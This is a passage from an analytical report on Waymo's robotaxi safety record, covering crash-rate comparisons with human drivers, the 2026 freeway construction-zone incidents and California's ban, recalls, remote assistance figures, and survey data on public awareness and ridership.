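| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

Austin is the only city where Waymo did worse than human drivers. It had two crashes there, and human drivers would be expected to have 1.9 over the same distance, a difference too small to mean much. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, and by its own analysis, its rate of injury crashes there is now 84% below the human rate.

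The mix of cities hardly affects the overall figure. Waymo did most of its driving in Phoenix and San Francisco, while the human average gives much more weight to Los Angeles. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's miles lowers the human average to 3.84, which reduces Waymo's advantage from 68% to 67%.

Teoh and colleagues also found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. That figure leaves out seven Waymo crashes in which nobody recorded how badly people were hurt. If all seven caused injuries, the reduction would be about 72%. There are too few crashes of particular types to draw firm conclusions about them. Waymo's three collisions with cyclists put its rate slightly above the human rate, but the data also fit a rate less than half the human one or more than three times it.

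### Why San Francisco has two human crash rates

For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while IIHS uses 1.27. Most of this fivefold difference can be explained, and the other cities help to show how.

| Injury crashes per million miles | Humans, according to Waymo | Humans, according to IIHS | Waymo's cars, according to Waymo | Waymo's cars, according to IIHS |
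|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.95 | 1.33 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.27 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Los Angeles | 2.49 | 1.73 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Austin | 3.25 | 1.42 | 0.52 | 0 |

Waymo's crash rates for human drivers are 47% higher than those from IIHS in Phoenix and 44% higher in Los Angeles. The correction for unreported crashes would by itself produce differences of about that size. In San Francisco, removing the correction only lowers the human rate from 6.71 to about 4.56.

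The next adjustment to undo accounts for where Waymo drives. Chen and colleagues found that it raised San Francisco's human crash rates by 10% to 47%, depending on crash severity. Those percentages are based on driving data through mid-2024, so they may not fit the latest data exactly. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be roughly 3.1 to 4.1, still about three times the IIHS figure.

Geography probably explains most of the remaining difference. Waymo uses crash records from the counties where its cars operate. Teoh and colleagues used the entire San Francisco urbanized area, which includes Oakland and other places around the bay, although Waymo's cars stayed roughly within the city during the study. Dense city streets have more crashes per mile than suburban ones, so including suburbs lowers the benchmark. The federal mileage estimate for the area also jumped by more than a quarter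 in 2024, possibly because of a data error, and a higher mileage estimate lowers the calculated crash rate.

Waymo's benchmark seems closer to the right one, since we want to know how often people crash on the streets that Waymo's cars use. But it relies on a national estimate of unreported crashes, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ from city to city. A fair reading is a reduction somewhere between the 76% that the IIHS injury figures imply and Waymo's 90%. The harshest comparison sets Waymo's crash rate of 0.67 against the lower human rate of 1.27, without correcting for unreported crashes. That is unfair to Waymo because it counts minor injuries only for Waymo, yet Waymo's rate is still 47% lower.

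None of this explains why the IIHS study found only 35% fewer crashes of all kinds in San Francisco. In *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026), Streetsblog SF suspected inconsistent police reporting, which is very likely right. Chen and colleagues note that some California police forces pass on few or none of their records of crashes without injuries. In the IIHS data, 53% of human crashes in the San Francisco area injured someone, compared with 29% in Phoenix. This is probably because many minor crashes in San Francisco are missing from the records, rather than because drivers there are that much worse at avoiding injuries. The missing records would make human drivers look safer than they are.

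### What insurance claims add

With insurance claims, researchers don't have to decide which crashes would have been reported to the police. The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied third-party claims, in which someone else seeks payment for damage or injury. Over 25.3 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars drew nine claims for property damage and two for injuries (Jang, 2026, *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*). Human drivers in the same places would have drawn about 75 and 25 over that distance, so Waymo's totals were 88% and 92% lower.

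The study also compared Waymo with human drivers in newer cars, which tend to have better safety equipment. Waymo still had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims, which suggests that modern cars explain little of its advantage. The claims also give some indication of who was responsible, which the crash rates don't. But two injury claims is a very small number, and Waymo helped produce the study.

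Jang asks how an insurer should price coverage for Waymo's cars in a city they have just entered. Insurers usually blend a city's own record with the average for all cities, giving the city's record more weight as it grows. Using 648 Waymo crashes in four metropolitan areas, Jang calculated that a city's own record deserved a weight of only 12% to 46%. If that is true of places where Waymo has driven for years, an insurer has very little evidence for setting prices in Denver or Tampa. Teoh and colleagues likewise warn that their results may not apply to new locations.

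### What kinds of crashes the cars have

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types between driverless cars and human drivers. This method cannot show who crashes more often, but because it needs no mileage data, it can include companies that keep their mileage secret.

Jang used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to sort the companies' crash descriptions into the categories used in a national sample of police-reported crashes of human-driven vehicles. Of the 828 incidents from 2021 through 2024, 576 happened with no driver on board, and about four-fifths of those were Waymo's.

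Two types of crash made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. For crashes in which a vehicle turned across the path of an oncoming one, as in a bad left turn, the driverless share was less than half the human share. For crashes involving no other road user, such as hitting a pole, it was between 19% and 56% of the human share, depending on which incidents Jang included.

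The finding about poles is better supported than the one about turning. The model classified only 74% of crashes correctly, but its errors made driverless cars look more prone to single-vehicle collisions, so the true difference is probably larger. Jang couldn't check the turning result as directly, and some of the alternative tests failed to confirm it. It is consistent with Waymo's very low number of injuries at intersections, although both analyses use the same federal reports.

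An earlier study, Abdel-Aty and Ding (2024), found that automated vehicles did better than human-driven ones in most conditions, but were about twice as likely to have an accident while turning and five times as likely at dawn or dusk. As Jang points out, the study mixed driverless cars with cars that have driver assistance, so its results are of little use for judging Waymo in particular.

In rear-end crashes, driverless cars are usually the ones in front. Jang found that other vehicles rear-ended them about eight times as often as they rear-ended other vehicles. Among human drivers the ratio is one to one, since every rear-end crash between two of them has one driver in front and one behind. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* found a similar pattern in reports on 78 driverless Waymo crashes that caused an injury or set off an airbag between August 2025 and March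 2026. In 48 of them, another vehicle had hit the Waymo from behind.

A car that is hit from behind may still have driven badly, for example by braking for no reason. If Waymo's cars did this constantly, people should rear-end them more often than they rear-end human-driven cars. Teoh and colleagues found that people rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often per mile, although with only 13 such crashes they couldn't quite rule out chance. Waymo's larger dataset shows about half the human rate of injuries in rear-end crashes. Sudden braking may well cause some crashes, but fewer than the cars avoid.

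Any study that relies on the crash descriptions has a weakness, because the companies write them. Jang's model tended to follow the company's account, so its results matched the recorded point of contact in only seven of the 26 crashes where that record showed the driverless car was the striking vehicle. Jang therefore used the points of contact for the rear-end comparison.

### Can Waymo's mileage be trusted?

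Every crash rate above uses a mileage figure from Waymo as its denominator, including those in the IIHS study, which took its figures from Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a paper by Waymo researchers. An exaggerated mileage would make the cars look safer than they are.

Waymo would have to have claimed more than three times its real mileage to have the same crash rate as human drivers in the IIHS study, and nearly six times in its own analysis. It also reports its California mileage to the state every quarter. A lie on that scale would be risky and hard to reconcile with the number of cars on the road.

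Smaller errors are possible, and it would be easy to rely less on Waymo's word. Teoh and colleagues want the federal government to require every company to report monthly mileage. Waymo's researchers want something similar. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues recommend that companies release detailed mileage and give independent researchers access to the data. More scrutiny would also be in Waymo's interest, since it has the best published record and its competitors disclose so little.

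### Empty cars

A human-driven car always has at least one person in it who could be hurt, but 31 of the 64 Waymos that crashed in the IIHS study had nobody aboard. Some of the reduction in injuries is therefore due to empty cars rather than good driving.

Teoh and colleagues found that 81% of the crashes with an empty Waymo damaged only property, compared with 55% of those with an occupied one. Jang found that 66% of human drivers' crashes injured someone, compared with 28% for all driverless cars and 44% for driverless cars with passengers. Empty cars therefore accounted for about 42% of the difference between human drivers and driverless cars in the share of crashes that injured someone.

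That percentage applies to how often a crash hurts someone, not to how often the cars crash. We can roughly estimate its effect on injury rates by assuming that the 31 empty cars had carried passengers and had injured people as often as the occupied ones did. Even if all the crashes of unknown severity caused injuries, Waymo would have had about 29 injury crashes instead of 21, or 0.58 per million miles, which is still about 61% below the human rate.

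Other evidence also suggests that empty cars don't explain the reduction in injuries. Waymo says its cars' airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside. The reduction in airbag crashes is as large as the reduction in injuries. An empty car can also hurt a pedestrian as easily as a full one, and Waymo's cars injure 93% fewer pedestrians than human drivers do.

A better version of the objection is that empty miles are extra driving. In California, Waymo now drives nearly two miles in total for every mile with a passenger. If each Waymo trip replaced one in a private car with no empty miles, Waymo would have about 1.3 injury crashes per million passenger miles, still around 65% below its human benchmark. The same adjustment to the IIHS figures for police-reportable crashes cuts Waymo's advantage from 68% to about 40%. This calculation understates Waymo's advantage when it replaces an Uber,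 because human taxis also drive empty. It would overstate the advantage if cheap robotaxis drew passengers from buses.

### Slower streets and no freeways

The published comparisons of crash rates cover only surface streets. Waymo says it hasn't driven far enough on freeways for a useful comparison, although *From Stoplights to On-Ramps*, by Scanlon, McMurry and colleagues, provides human benchmarks for one. There is no good statistical evidence yet on whether Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers on freeways, where 22% of the human crashes in the IIHS data happened.

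Even on surface streets, Waymo's crashes and the human crashes they are compared with happened on different mixes of roads. Teoh and colleagues found that nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. None of Waymo's happened on roads with limits above 45, while about a fifth of the human ones did. This may be partly because Waymo's driving is concentrated in city centers. City centers have more crashes per mile, which would make Waymo look worse in the comparison, but their lower speeds probably make those crashes less severe, which would make it look better.

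Neither the Waymo data nor the human data includes crashes in snow, because Waymo's five established markets get so little of it. Darkness probably makes the comparison less favorable to Waymo. It was dark in 41% of Waymo's crashes and 27% of human ones, which would make sense if taxis do a larger share of their driving at night, when human crash rates are higher. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues set out to build benchmarks that account for this. Chen and colleagues found that adjusting for the time of day changed the human crash rate in San Francisco by between -2% and +16%.

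### Average drivers and careful ones

The human benchmark includes people who are drunk, texting or half asleep. Streetsblog SF calls this benchmark "way too low", and IIHS accepts the basic point. Teoh and colleagues write that beating the average driver doesn't by itself make a car "safe", because the average reflects how people drive rather than how well they could.

The right comparison depends on the decision. If a city wants to know what will happen when Waymos replace ordinary traffic, the average human crash rate is the right benchmark, since ordinary traffic includes drunk drivers. A sober, careful person deciding whether to drive home or take a Waymo needs to know how often sober, careful drivers crash.

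Nobody can reliably compare Waymo with sober, attentive drivers, because nobody knows how many miles people drive in that state. Some researchers have tried using professional drivers as the benchmark instead. UMTRI's *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human driver benchmarks* (2023) describes a University of Michigan study of human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, and *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compares driverless cars with human Uber drivers there. But the Uber comparison covered only about a million driverless Waymo miles, and Waymo says public data still don't allow a full comparison with ride-hail drivers.

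To match Waymo in the IIHS study, a careful driver would need to crash less than a third as often as the average driver. Some people may manage that, but it would be hard because careful drivers also get hit by careless ones. There is strong evidence that Waymo is safer than the average driver, but much weaker evidence that it is safer than the best drivers.

### Deaths

Fatal crashes matter most, but there is the least evidence about them. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 for every 100 million miles. At that rate, about six human drivers would have been in fatal crashes over the 271.3 million miles Waymo has covered.

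Waymo does not publish a separate figure for fatal crashes because, it says, it hasn't driven enough for a meaningful comparison. Other sources show at least two. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a group of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and one person died, according to Humanoid Liability's *Waymo 2025 incident tracker*. That September, a motorcyclist died after running into the back of a Waymo and being thrown into the path of another car, according to Understanding AI. Waymo's three crashes with a serious injury or worse should include any deaths, so there have been two or three fatal crashes, unless there was another for which Waymo couldn't get the police report.

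Two or three fatal crashes is fewer than six, but luck could explain the difference. If Waymo's cars were exactly as deadly as human drivers, we would see two or fewer fatal crashes about 6% of the time, and three or fewer about 15% of the time. Researchers usually want that chance to be below 5%. With two fatal crashes, Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from 96% below the human rate to about 20% above it.

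The expected six is also uncertain, and may be too high. The human figure includes fast suburban roads, where crashes are more likely to kill and where Waymo has done little driving. Scanlon and colleagues put the national average at 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, which would mean about three deaths over Waymo's distance. That average includes freeways and counts people killed rather than vehicles involved, so it isn't a proper benchmark either. But if the right number is closer to four than to six, two or three fatal crashes would not be unusual.

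Waymo's case that its cars save lives rests on indirect evidence. The cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers do, and software can't be drunk or distracted by a phone. Waymo also tested its software in simulations of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, but they come from Waymo's simulations of its own product.

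Better evidence may come soon. If Waymo drove the same distance again and its fatal crashes stayed at a third of the expected number, its total would be four, compared with 12 expected for human drivers. If Waymo were no safer than human drivers, the chance of it having so few would be less than 1%. At November's pace of 6 million miles a week, Waymo would cover the additional distance in about ten months.

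## Incident records: what crash rates leave out

Crash rates count only collisions. If a Waymo drives between the cones into a freeway work zone and leaves without hitting anything, the trip adds a few miles to the company's total but no crash. In November 2026, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways largely because of events like that. Regulators' orders, recalls and investigations cover failures that crash studies miss, but they rarely include how often the cars handled the same situation correctly.

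### The spring freeway pause

On April 11, 2026, a Waymo in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a freeway construction zone. Five more did the same on April 19. Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it had improved how its cars respond to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active construction.

Waymo described these events in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and attributed them to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. The Washington Times (2026) quoted a passenger, Elliot Slade, who said the car "started freaking out" as the lanes merged.

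Waymo restricted freeway driving again on May 19. In June it gave every driverless car new software to recognize construction zones better, rank them above other hazards, and slow down if the car might be in one. Waymo told NHTSA that it began returning to freeways on June 25, but Hubbard dates the return to the end of July. The earliest trips may not have carried public riders.

### California's November order

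The new software did not solve the problem. Eight more incidents occurred in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, according to Waymo's latest filings, as reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Three more followed on November 9.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) singled out two episodes. On November 5, three Waymos entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars that were running a traffic break, a moving roadblock that slows the traffic behind it. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down. A video of the encounter spread widely.

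The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on November 11 and announced the ban on November 17. It found that their freeway driving posed an "imminent hazard to public safety" because of "recurring incursions" into construction zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The ban covers both Waymo's passenger service and its driverless testing (MyNewsLA, 2026, *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*).

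Waymo replied that there were no injuries or collisions on Route 101. It also called the episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter. That description is hard to accept because there were 11 closed-lane incidents in under six weeks, after 13 in the spring and a software update to the whole freeway fleet.

The DMV has no authority outside California, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, the other places that had them. This was sensible, since cars that run the same software are likely to have the same flaws. Waymo continued to give rides on ordinary streets and to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

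At the end of November, Waymo still had no fix for the closed-lane problem. The DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the ban, and has given no timeline.

### What a Waymo recall involves

On November 19, Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and the other concerns intersections where police direct traffic by hand. *Waymo Llc Safety Recalls*, a listing of federal data, shows six earlier recalls since 2024, for a total of eight.

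Waymo's recalls are mostly formal notices of changes it is making or has already made, because it owns all of its cars and can update their software itself. The owner of a recalled family car usually has to take it to a dealer. Waymo's six earlier recalls add up to 13,057 vehicles, nearly three times its present fleet, because most of the cars were included in several recalls.

These are the recalls from 2025 and 2026:

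| Filed | Vehicles | What the cars did | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 1,212 | Hit gates, chains and similar barriers | New software, fully installed by December 2024 |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove past stopped school buses | New software, fully installed by November 17, 2025 |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads | Limits on when and where the cars drive, with a final fix still in development at the time of filing |
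| June 2026 | 3,871 | Drove into freeway construction zones | New software, fully installed by June 29 |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Drove into closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving, and no software fix as of November 30 |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Failed to stay stopped for police hand signals | New software, installed before the filing |

The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* notes that one report gave 3,871 as the number of vehicles covered by the November recalls. That is the June figure, so someone probably copied it from the earlier filing.

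A recall can come months after the fault is fixed, as Waymo's barrier recall did. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 after Waymo cars collided with gates and chains. Waymo eventually identified 16 such collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone. It finished updating the fleet in December 2024 but did not decide on a recall until the following May, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). Anyone who took the recall that month to mean the cars were still running the faulty software was mistaken.

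The flood recall is closer to the freeway case, because Waymo responded by keeping its cars away from the danger. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit. The car detected water that it might not be able to cross and slowed down, but kept going. That day, Waymo used weather restrictions and map changes to keep its cars off faster roads when and where flooding was likely, as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records. This protects people immediately, but it reduces the service and doesn't make the software better at judging floods.

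### Stopped school buses

Drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In the fall of 2025, Waymos sometimes stopped for a bus and then drove on too early.

The cause was a feature that keeps the cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the feature had not caused this behavior before August 2025, when the company released software that changed how the cars predict what others on the road intend to do. With the new predictions, the software could treat a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and move it out of the way.

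An update meant to improve the cars had therefore made the whole driverless fleet worse at something important. A crash rate would not have shown this, because none of the cars hit anyone. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations connected with the fault, all between September 25 and November 14. It began installing a fix on November 5 and finished on November 17.

NHTSA was already investigating because of a media report about a Waymo that turned across the front of a stopped bus, near students who were getting off. In its December 3 letter, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), the agency asked how many times each Waymo had encountered a stopped school bus. Judging the 12 citations requires that number, because 12 violations would be appalling in 200 encounters but might be better than human drivers manage in 200,000.

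The Verge Today's *Waymo 170 million miles safety crashes injuries* notes that people reported further school bus incidents after the recall. As with the freeway work zones, a completed recall shows that Waymo installed a remedy, but not whether it worked.

### The child in Santa Monica

On January 23, 2026, a Waymo hit a child within two blocks of an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during morning drop-off. The child had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo reported minor injuries. Other children and a crossing guard were nearby, and nobody was in the car to supervise it.

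The injury statistics count this crash as a single event, but they can't show whether the car drove carefully enough for a street full of children. NHTSA opened an investigation into that question five days after the crash. Its *ODI Resume* (2026) lists the car's speed, its intended behavior around schools at drop-off and pick-up times, and what it did after the impact among the matters to examine.

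Waymo said the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before it hit the child, and that, according to its own model, an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14. If so, the car reacted better than most people could have. But a careful driver who saw double-parked cars and children outside a school might already have been going slower than 17.

### Blocked ambulances and stalled cars

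A car that stops when its software can't handle a situation will rarely injure anyone directly, but it can do harm by blocking the way. During the Austin shooting in March 2026, a Waymo blocked an ambulance for about two minutes before a police officer had to move the car by hand. The Verge Today points out that such delays rarely appear in the data Waymo must send to the federal government.

Stalled cars cause the most trouble when many of them stall at once. During a large power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymos stopped at intersections where the traffic lights had gone dark, adding to the congestion. Waymo said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But some cars sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go, and so many arrived at once that the replies came late.

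One remote agent for every 43 cars is plenty when cars get stuck at different times for unrelated reasons, but far too few when a blackout leaves hundreds of them needing help in the same hour.

The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August that as the service spread, the cars kept encountering situations they weren't prepared for. We should expect this even if the software is improving, because a fleet that drives ten times as far will encounter about ten times as many rare events, and new cities add some that didn't occur in the old ones.

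### How often the cars need help

Waymo's cars made 161,824 remote assistance stops in California in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hubbard. This is about 1,760 a day, or 4 for every 100 rides.

The total behind the 4% figure includes stops by empty cars, so it isn't the share of passengers who sit in a stuck car. There were 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles, and the average ride was 4.25 miles. If stops are as common with passengers aboard as without, about 2% of rides, or one in 48, would include one.

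Each of the 161,824 stops might have involved a quick answer about which lane to use, or a car that blocked a street until someone came to fetch it. The total doesn't separate these cases, so it isn't a count of failures. It also doesn't show that anyone steered a car remotely. A low number wouldn't prove the cars were safe either, because the most worrying cars in this section drove past a school bus or into a work zone without stopping to ask for help, which would have been much better.

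The rate of requests per mile was the same as in the second quarter, so the cars did not become more self-sufficient over the summer. If the rate stays the same, Waymo's remote staff will have to handle more requests as its mileage grows.

### Fewer collisions, more complaints

Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter, down from 291 in the second, even though its cars drove farther. The rate fell from about 10.3 collisions per million miles to 6.0, the lowest in the seven quarters for which the state has published figures in this format. The rate per ride also fell, by about 29%, so more driving without passengers doesn't fully explain the improvement.

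California counts any contact, however minor, so these figures can't be compared with the human crash rates in published studies. One good quarter could also be partly luck. Still, a drop this large suggests that the cars were getting better at avoiding contact while Waymo was struggling with freeway closures.

Hubbard also found that complaints rose that quarter, even though ridership fell slightly. But people can complain about a long wait, a bad drop-off or a blocked driveway, and a total that includes all of these is a poor measure of danger. It may be a better measure of how pleasant the service is to use or live beside.

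### Uber in 2018 and Cruise in 2023

Waymo's freeway ban is mild compared with what happened to two of its former rivals, each after a single crash.

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and the employee behind the wheel to supervise it had been looking at a phone. Federal investigators found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Arizona suspended Uber's testing, and Uber soon closed its program there. The company resumed limited tests elsewhere, then agreed in December 2020 to sell its self-driving division to Aurora, another developer.

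On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, which General Motors owned. The taxi also hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

Three weeks later, the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It called the cars unsafe and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information, after a dispute over whether the company had shown officials the video of the dragging. Cruise halted driverless service nationwide, and its chief executive resigned. The company never reopened driverless service to the public, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi work in December 2024.

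Neither crash shows how safe Waymo is, because a human supervisor failed in Tempe and another driver started the collision in San Francisco. But the Cruise case shows why regulators care about what a car does after an impact, which NHTSA included in its Santa Monica investigation. It also shows how much a company can lose if officials stop trusting its account of a crash.

### Why restrict a car that injures fewer people?

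These incidents don't overturn the 81% reduction in injury crashes that IIHS found, but that finding covers only surface streets. The published averages would not show it if Waymo were much safer than human drivers in downtown Phoenix but less safe in freeway work zones.

The absence of collisions in the fall incidents is also weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. If a car entering a closed lane had a one-in-ten chance of hitting someone or something, eleven such entries would still end without a collision about 31% of the time. Waymo's clean record so far therefore can't rule out a risk that high, which would be intolerable for road workers with little more than cones between them and the traffic.

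A repeated mistake is more serious when cars share software. If one Waymo drives into a work zone, thousands of others may be prone to the same mistake, and seven of them made it on May 18. A person driving into a work zone is almost no evidence about the next driver. But one good update can correct every Waymo, so it is reasonable to keep the cars away from a hazard until that update exists.

The best objection to the ban is that people drive into work zones too. Nobody can tell from a list of incidents whether Waymos do so more often per freeway mile than human drivers. If the ban sends passengers back to human-driven cars, it might cause more injuries than it prevents. The lack of good freeway crash statistics makes that hard to check.

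The DMV still had a strong case, because the problem recurred after Waymo had identified it in the spring and installed a remedy. The order was also narrow, leaving Waymo free to keep driving on city streets, where the evidence for its safety is strongest. A person who hears about the ban can reasonably decide not to trust a Waymo on the freeway, but the ban does not show that Waymos injure more people than human drivers do on city streets.

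## Surveys of knowledge: who has heard of, seen or ridden in a driverless taxi

About eight in ten American adults have heard of driverless taxis, and at most one in ten has ridden in one. People are much less sure where the taxis operate, and nobody seems to have measured whether they know how large Waymo's service is.

### Eight in ten have heard of driverless taxis

The best evidence on awareness comes from the Transportation Heartbeat of America, a yearly survey by a group of universities. *Transportation Heartbeat of America Survey Wave 1* (2025), by Robbennolt, Beliveau and colleagues, describes the first round, conducted in late 2024 and January 2025. The researchers used an online opinion panel, whose members volunteer to take surveys, and set quotas for age, sex, race, education, income and region. To catch careless respondents, they included two questions that told people which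 answer to pick and dropped anyone who finished in under ten minutes.

The second round surveyed 8,567 adults in February and March 2026. Respondents first answered whether they knew that companies offer autonomous vehicles as a ride-hailing service, and then whether they had seen such a vehicle. Only those who had seen one got a third question: "Have you ridden in an autonomous vehicle?" Batur and Pendyala report that 81% knew of the service and 7% had ridden in an autonomous vehicle.

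So Yglesias's remark that people "don't seem to realize" driverless taxis exist is wrong about most adults today. It may have been right in 2024, when Waymo served only a few cities. The remaining 19% is still about 50 million adults.

The 81% may be a little too high, because asking people whether they are aware of a service also tells them that it exists. People could also truthfully say yes while knowing very little, for example if they once saw a headline about a robotaxi in San Francisco.

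Some people who have heard of these cars misunderstand what they are. In April 2026, 58% of 2,898 vehicle owners correctly identified full automation, up from 43% two years earlier, according to JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026). Some of the others may think that a Tesla with a human supervisor is fully automated.

There is less evidence on how many people know Waymo by name. In 2024, Kathleen Rizk of JD Power said that most people were not familiar with robotaxi brands. YouGov, a polling company, tracks awareness of the Waymo name, impressions of the company and willingness to consider using it. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* reports that in 2026 impressions worsened while willingness to consider using Waymo rose. That rise could reflect growing awareness of the name, but it doesn't show how many people recognize it.

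### Do people know where the taxis are?

YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) came closer to testing what people know. On May 1–5, 2026, YouGov asked 1,112 adult citizens from its opt-in panel, "As far as you know, are driverless taxis currently available in your state?" The results were 28% yes, 32% no and 40% not sure.

At the time, Waymo carried passengers in Arizona, California, Texas, Georgia, Florida and Tennessee. About 35% of Americans live in those six states, according to the Census Bureau's 2024 population estimates. The table compares that share with the answers YouGov received in each region.

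| Region | Live in a state with Waymo | Said yes | Said no | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northeast | 0% | 11% | 49% | 40% |
| Midwest | 0% | 16% | 37% | 47% |
| South | 55% | 31% | 27% | 43% |
| West | 59% | 48% | 26% | 26% |
| United States | 35% | 28% | 32% | 40% |

The national figure of 28% overstates what the public knows, because some people said yes in regions where Waymo had no service. They may have been thinking of test cars or another company. Excluding the Northeast and Midwest, people who said yes made up about 23% of the country, while 35% of the country lived in a state with Waymo. So at most two-thirds of the people in those states knew about the service. In the South, at most 56% did.

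Most of the others weren't misinformed, though. In the South, 27% said no, but 45% lived in states without Waymo, so all of those answers could have been correct. The same is true in the West. The poll clearly shows that many people don't know. The regional figures are rough, with margins of error of six to eight points in the South and West.

YouGov also asked whether driverless taxis were available in the respondent's own city or town, and 19% said yes. About 19% of the population lives in the 11 metropolitan areas that Waymo served that May. The match is partly coincidental, because about a fifth of the yes answers came from the Northeast and Midwest. Many people in the 11 areas live outside the part Waymo serves, and could reasonably have answered yes or no.

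### Nobody has asked about scale

Pollsters do not seem to have asked Americans in any published survey how many cities have driverless taxis, how many rides the taxis give, or whether anyone sits behind the wheel. The 81% who have heard of the service could include people who think it consists of a few dozen experimental cars or that every car has a safety driver.

The claim that the public has missed how far Waymo has gone depends mostly on whether people know how big the service is. Someone can know that the taxis exist and still be wrong about their number by a factor of a hundred. A pollster could test this by asking whether driverless taxis give hundreds, thousands, tens of thousands or hundreds of thousands of rides a week. Until one does, we can't say whether the typical American underestimates the size of the service.

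### How many people have ridden

Pew surveyed 5,119 adults from its American Trends Panel on February 17–23, 2026. Pew recruits the panel by drawing home addresses at random. The table in Bishop's report describes the question as whether people "ever ride in a driverless car." 5% said they do, 93% said they don't, and the rest were unsure or didn't answer.

Gallup's poll of October 1–16, 2025 found twice that figure, with 10% of adults saying they had ever ridden in a driverless car (James, *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*). Gallup normally interviews about 1,000 adults by telephone for polls in this series.

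In its May poll, YouGov asked people whether they would want to ride in a driverless car if they had the chance, and 4% chose "I already have".

| Survey | Dates | Adults | How it finds people | What it asked about | Have ridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | October 2025 | Usually about 1,000 | Random sample | Ever having ridden in a "driverless car" | 10% |
| Pew | February 2026 | 5,119 | Random sample | Whether people "ever ride" in a "driverless car" | 5% |
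| Heartbeat | February–March 2026 | 8,567 | Volunteer panel with quotas | Having ridden in an "autonomous vehicle", if they had seen one | 7% |
| YouGov | May 2026 | 1,112 | Volunteer panel | Wanting to ride in a "driverless car" | 4% "already have" |

Between February 20 and May 10, 2026, the University of Southern California (USC) asked a narrower question of 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County, where driverless taxi service is heavy. According to Thomas and Sandlin (2026), *Mobility & Sustainability Tracking Report, Waves 1-6*, USC draws its panel from a random sample of addresses and lends a tablet to anyone without internet access. About 71% of those invited completed the survey.

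USC's *What Angelenos Think About Driverless Cars and AI's Threat to Hollywood Jobs* (2026) reports that 5% of respondents had used an autonomous ride-hailing service like Waymo to get around Los Angeles in the past year, while about 28% had used a service with a driver, like Uber or Lyft.

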